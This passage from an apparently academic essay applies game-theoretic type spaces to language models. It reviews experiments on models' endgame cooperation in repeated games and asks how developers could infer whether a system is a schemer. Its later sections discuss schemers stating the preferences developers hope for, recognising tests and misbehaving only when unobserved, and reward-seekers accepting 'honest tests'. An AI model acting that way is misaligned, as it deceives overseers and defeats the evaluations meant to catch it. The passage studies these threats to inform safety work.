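| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 75.6 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

People playing finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round, and Affonso compares its play to the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro, like the other most capable models, played only against fixed strategies, so it only had to recognise that its opponent reciprocated, without working out what a normal opponent would do. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting only in round 10 against tit for tat earns 32, while defecting in rounds 9 and 10 or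 cooperating throughout earns 30. In the ten-period reputation equilibrium worked out earlier, however, normal players start to defect in period 6.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not be inclined to apply backward induction. It might also be copying its opponents, since it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after they cooperated and 4.5 per cent after they defected. A perfect copier would cooperate in round 10 as often as its opponents had in round 9. Raising the gain from defecting in the final round would help to separate these explanations, because a player who places a limited value on cooperation would eventually defect, while a copier would still repeat its opponent's last move.

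Smaller models may not respond to a last round. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a four-player public goods game. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6. Human contributions start at about half of the available tokens and decline over ten rounds. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and didn't fall even when Teo explicitly marked the final round. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that they respond to the general kind of game they are in and don't reason back from its last round.

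In other experiments, play did change near the end. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of ten-round games between three agents. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), players choose numbers, and higher numbers are less cooperative. An agent that had returned to 3.75 after a dispute moved to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25, its exact best reply, in the last round.

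Some language models thus defect only at the end, some keep cooperating, and some defect from the start. But the frequencies in Affonso's data are a weak basis for a prior, because the nine most capable models played each combination of game and opponent only once. One table lists between 56 and 90 cooperation games for each of these models, while a note on methods gives as few as seven ten-round sequences per model.

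The frequencies also change between versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. A weight estimated from one version may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

### Asking a model what it prefers

A more direct approach is to give a model many choices between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) does this to test whether the model's stated preferences fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and concludes that developers may need to shape models' values directly instead of only adjusting behaviour.

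Coherence is informative because it rarely happens by accident. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and random answers would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 10 million attempts. Choices between gambles can also reveal how strong the preferences are. If a model is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C, B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. A modeller needs these utilities to describe a payoff type.

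But a coherent ranking may not be the one that guides the model's actions. A model that always picked the alphabetically first outcome would also be consistent. A schemer that expected developers to read its answers would have a reason to state the preferences the developers hoped for.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more general objection. Some researchers attribute goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour, and others look for internal states that correspond to goals. The paper argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A modeller could reply that a type only needs to predict what the system will do. This works for a commitment type, which is just a plan. It works less well when the modeller needs to predict behaviour in situations nobody has observed, which is the main reason to attribute a goal to a system.

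### How much the prior matters to a software agent

Programmers faced a practical version of this problem when they built software agents to play with unfamiliar partners. Such an agent starts with a prior over a fixed list of types, updates it after each move and plans its reply. A few observations can change these beliefs a great deal, so one might expect the initial probabilities to matter little and set them all equal.

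*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) compared ten automatic methods of computing a prior from a list of types. The choice of method significantly affected how well the agents did in the long term. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (2019) found that planning further ahead can make this effect larger or smaller.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 0, 6 and 1 against someone who is either a grim cooperator or an unconditional one. If the agent considers only the current round, it defects whatever its prior. If it plans for ten rounds, its prior matters, and it should cooperate until the last round if the probability of a grim cooperator is above 20 per cent.

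In the other example, a safe action earns 0.5 per round, and a risky one earns 1 with one type of partner and 0 with another. An agent that looks one round ahead tries the risky action only if the good partner has a probability above 50 per cent. Over ten rounds, the agent should try it if that probability is above about 9 per cent, because a single trial loses at most 0.5 and shows which partner it has. Planning ahead makes the prior less important if the agent can learn at little risk, but more important if an experiment can permanently damage the relationship.

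The list doesn't always have to contain the partner's exact type. The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros included a program that considered only four types: tit for tat, the grim cooperator, and players who always cooperate or always defect. Most of its opponents, including the language models, were none of these. It still grew more than any other strategy, from 2 players to 7, in the tournament with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and a 10 per cent chance of ending. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, it died out.

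### When early behaviour doesn't separate the types

Estimating a type from behaviour is hard mainly because a player may gain by imitating another type until late in the game, as normal players did in Fudenberg and Maskin's constructions. In Affonso's data, the cooperation rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by less than 6 percentage points in each of the first nine rounds, and by 27 in the tenth. Whether or not either model was imitating another type, someone who had watched only the first nine rounds would have had little reason to expect the larger gap.

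An experimenter can run the tenth and last round of a laboratory game as often as they like. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to know which situation an AI system would treat as the last round. For a schemer, it would be a situation in which developers could no longer correct the system.

Reading a model's reasoning may help, but it doesn't always give advance warning of a change in behaviour. The Gemini 3 models often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" up to round 9, then switched to words such as "defect" in round 10, when their behaviour also changed. Affonso only counted words, so a closer reading might have found a plan earlier. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a small reasoning model and estimates, after each sentence of its reasoning, the probability the model assigns to the opponent always cooperating and how likely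 the model is to defect. Such measurements could help to separate a model's beliefs from its goals, which are hard to distinguish from its moves alone.

Another option is to create a last round deliberately. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside an isolated environment. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode should take the offer and set its reward to the maximum, if it believes the developers. A schemer, or a system that wants to influence what happens in deployment, has a reason to decline, because developers might not deploy it if it accepts.

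Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has the intended motivation, a 30 per cent chance that it seeks reward, a 10 per cent chance that it seeks influence and a 10 per cent chance that it is a schemer. Nine in ten reward-seekers fail the test, and systems of the other types all pass. If the system passes, the probability that it has the intended motivation rises to 68 per cent, but the probability that it is a schemer also rises, to 14 per cent. Developers who train against failures would make this worse by selecting for types that pass. They can avoid this by keeping some checks out of training, but Redwood Research warns that competition may push them to train against the warning signs anyway.

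Passing tests is even weaker evidence if the system can recognise them. Suppose a schemer recognises a test 95 per cent of the time and misbehaves whenever it doesn't. Passing 20 independent tests would reduce the odds of scheming to about 36 per cent of their previous value. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, the odds would fall by only 2 per cent. If the system recognises all 20 tests by the same feature, passing them all provides little more evidence than passing one.

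Experiments with games show that some models adjust to small cues about their situation, though they don't measure how well models recognise tests. When the chance of the game ending was 75 per cent, Gemini referred to the time horizon in 146 of 148 sampled explanations and almost always defected. A model that can use a stated probability might also use signs that it is in a test. A model's uncertainty about its situation can also help developers. Redwood Research thinks a reward-seeker may behave in deployment as if it were still in training, because it can't rule out that it is.

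### What a defensible type space would need

The earlier theorems suggest four requirements for a type space over an AI system's objectives. These are inferences from results about abstract players, and nobody has proved that meeting them would make predictions about real AI systems reliable.

The list of types should contain the system's true type, or one that behaves very similarly, as Kalai and Lehrer's grain-of-truth condition and Carey's faulty system show. A list taken from game theory alone would probably be incomplete. Affonso found that LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected, which matches no standard strategy. The success of the four-type program suggests that a close substitute can be good enough, but it has to behave like the true type in the endgame too.

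The weights on types, including the relative weights of the unusual ones, should rest on evidence. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, whether normal players cooperated could depend on the relative probabilities of grim and unconditional cooperators. We can estimate such weights from observed play when the types behave differently. When they don't, we need other evidence, such as an understanding of which motivations training tends to produce. At present that means arguments like the one about unused reasoning in schemers, which suggest whether a weight should be higher or lower but not by how much.

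A type space should also limit how far payoffs can differ from the normal ones, because a tight enough limit prevents the modeller from producing whatever outcome he likes. Current AI models may already exceed that limit. In the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, defecting in the last round gains at least 1 whatever the opponent does. If a payoff-maximising model cooperates anyway, its payoff for at least one outcome must differ from the normal one by 0.5 or more, and the near-payoff theorem requires all differences to be smaller than that. The theorem also doesn't apply if the model cooperates out of habit, because it assumes that every player maximises. Limiting payoffs also conflicts with the first requirement, because each strange type that a modeller adds to include the true one makes a common limit harder to defend.

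Finally, the conclusions should still hold when someone adds more types. Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee to a patient player does, since it requires only that one committed type be possible. But adding types can undermine the conclusion that a system is safe because it has passed every test so far. Like Evans and Thomas, a critic can add a type that behaves identically in those tests and differently afterwards.

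Some decisions depend less on the list of types. Suppose deploying a system gains 1 if it behaves well and loses 50 if it is a schemer. Deployment is worthwhile only if the total probability of all scheming types is below about 2 per cent, and evidence from behaviour can hardly establish that. If restrictions on the system's access reduce the possible loss to 2, deployment is worthwhile at any probability below one third. The developers would no longer need to know which harmful types exist or how likely each one is, but they would have to be sure that the restrictions hold against all of them.
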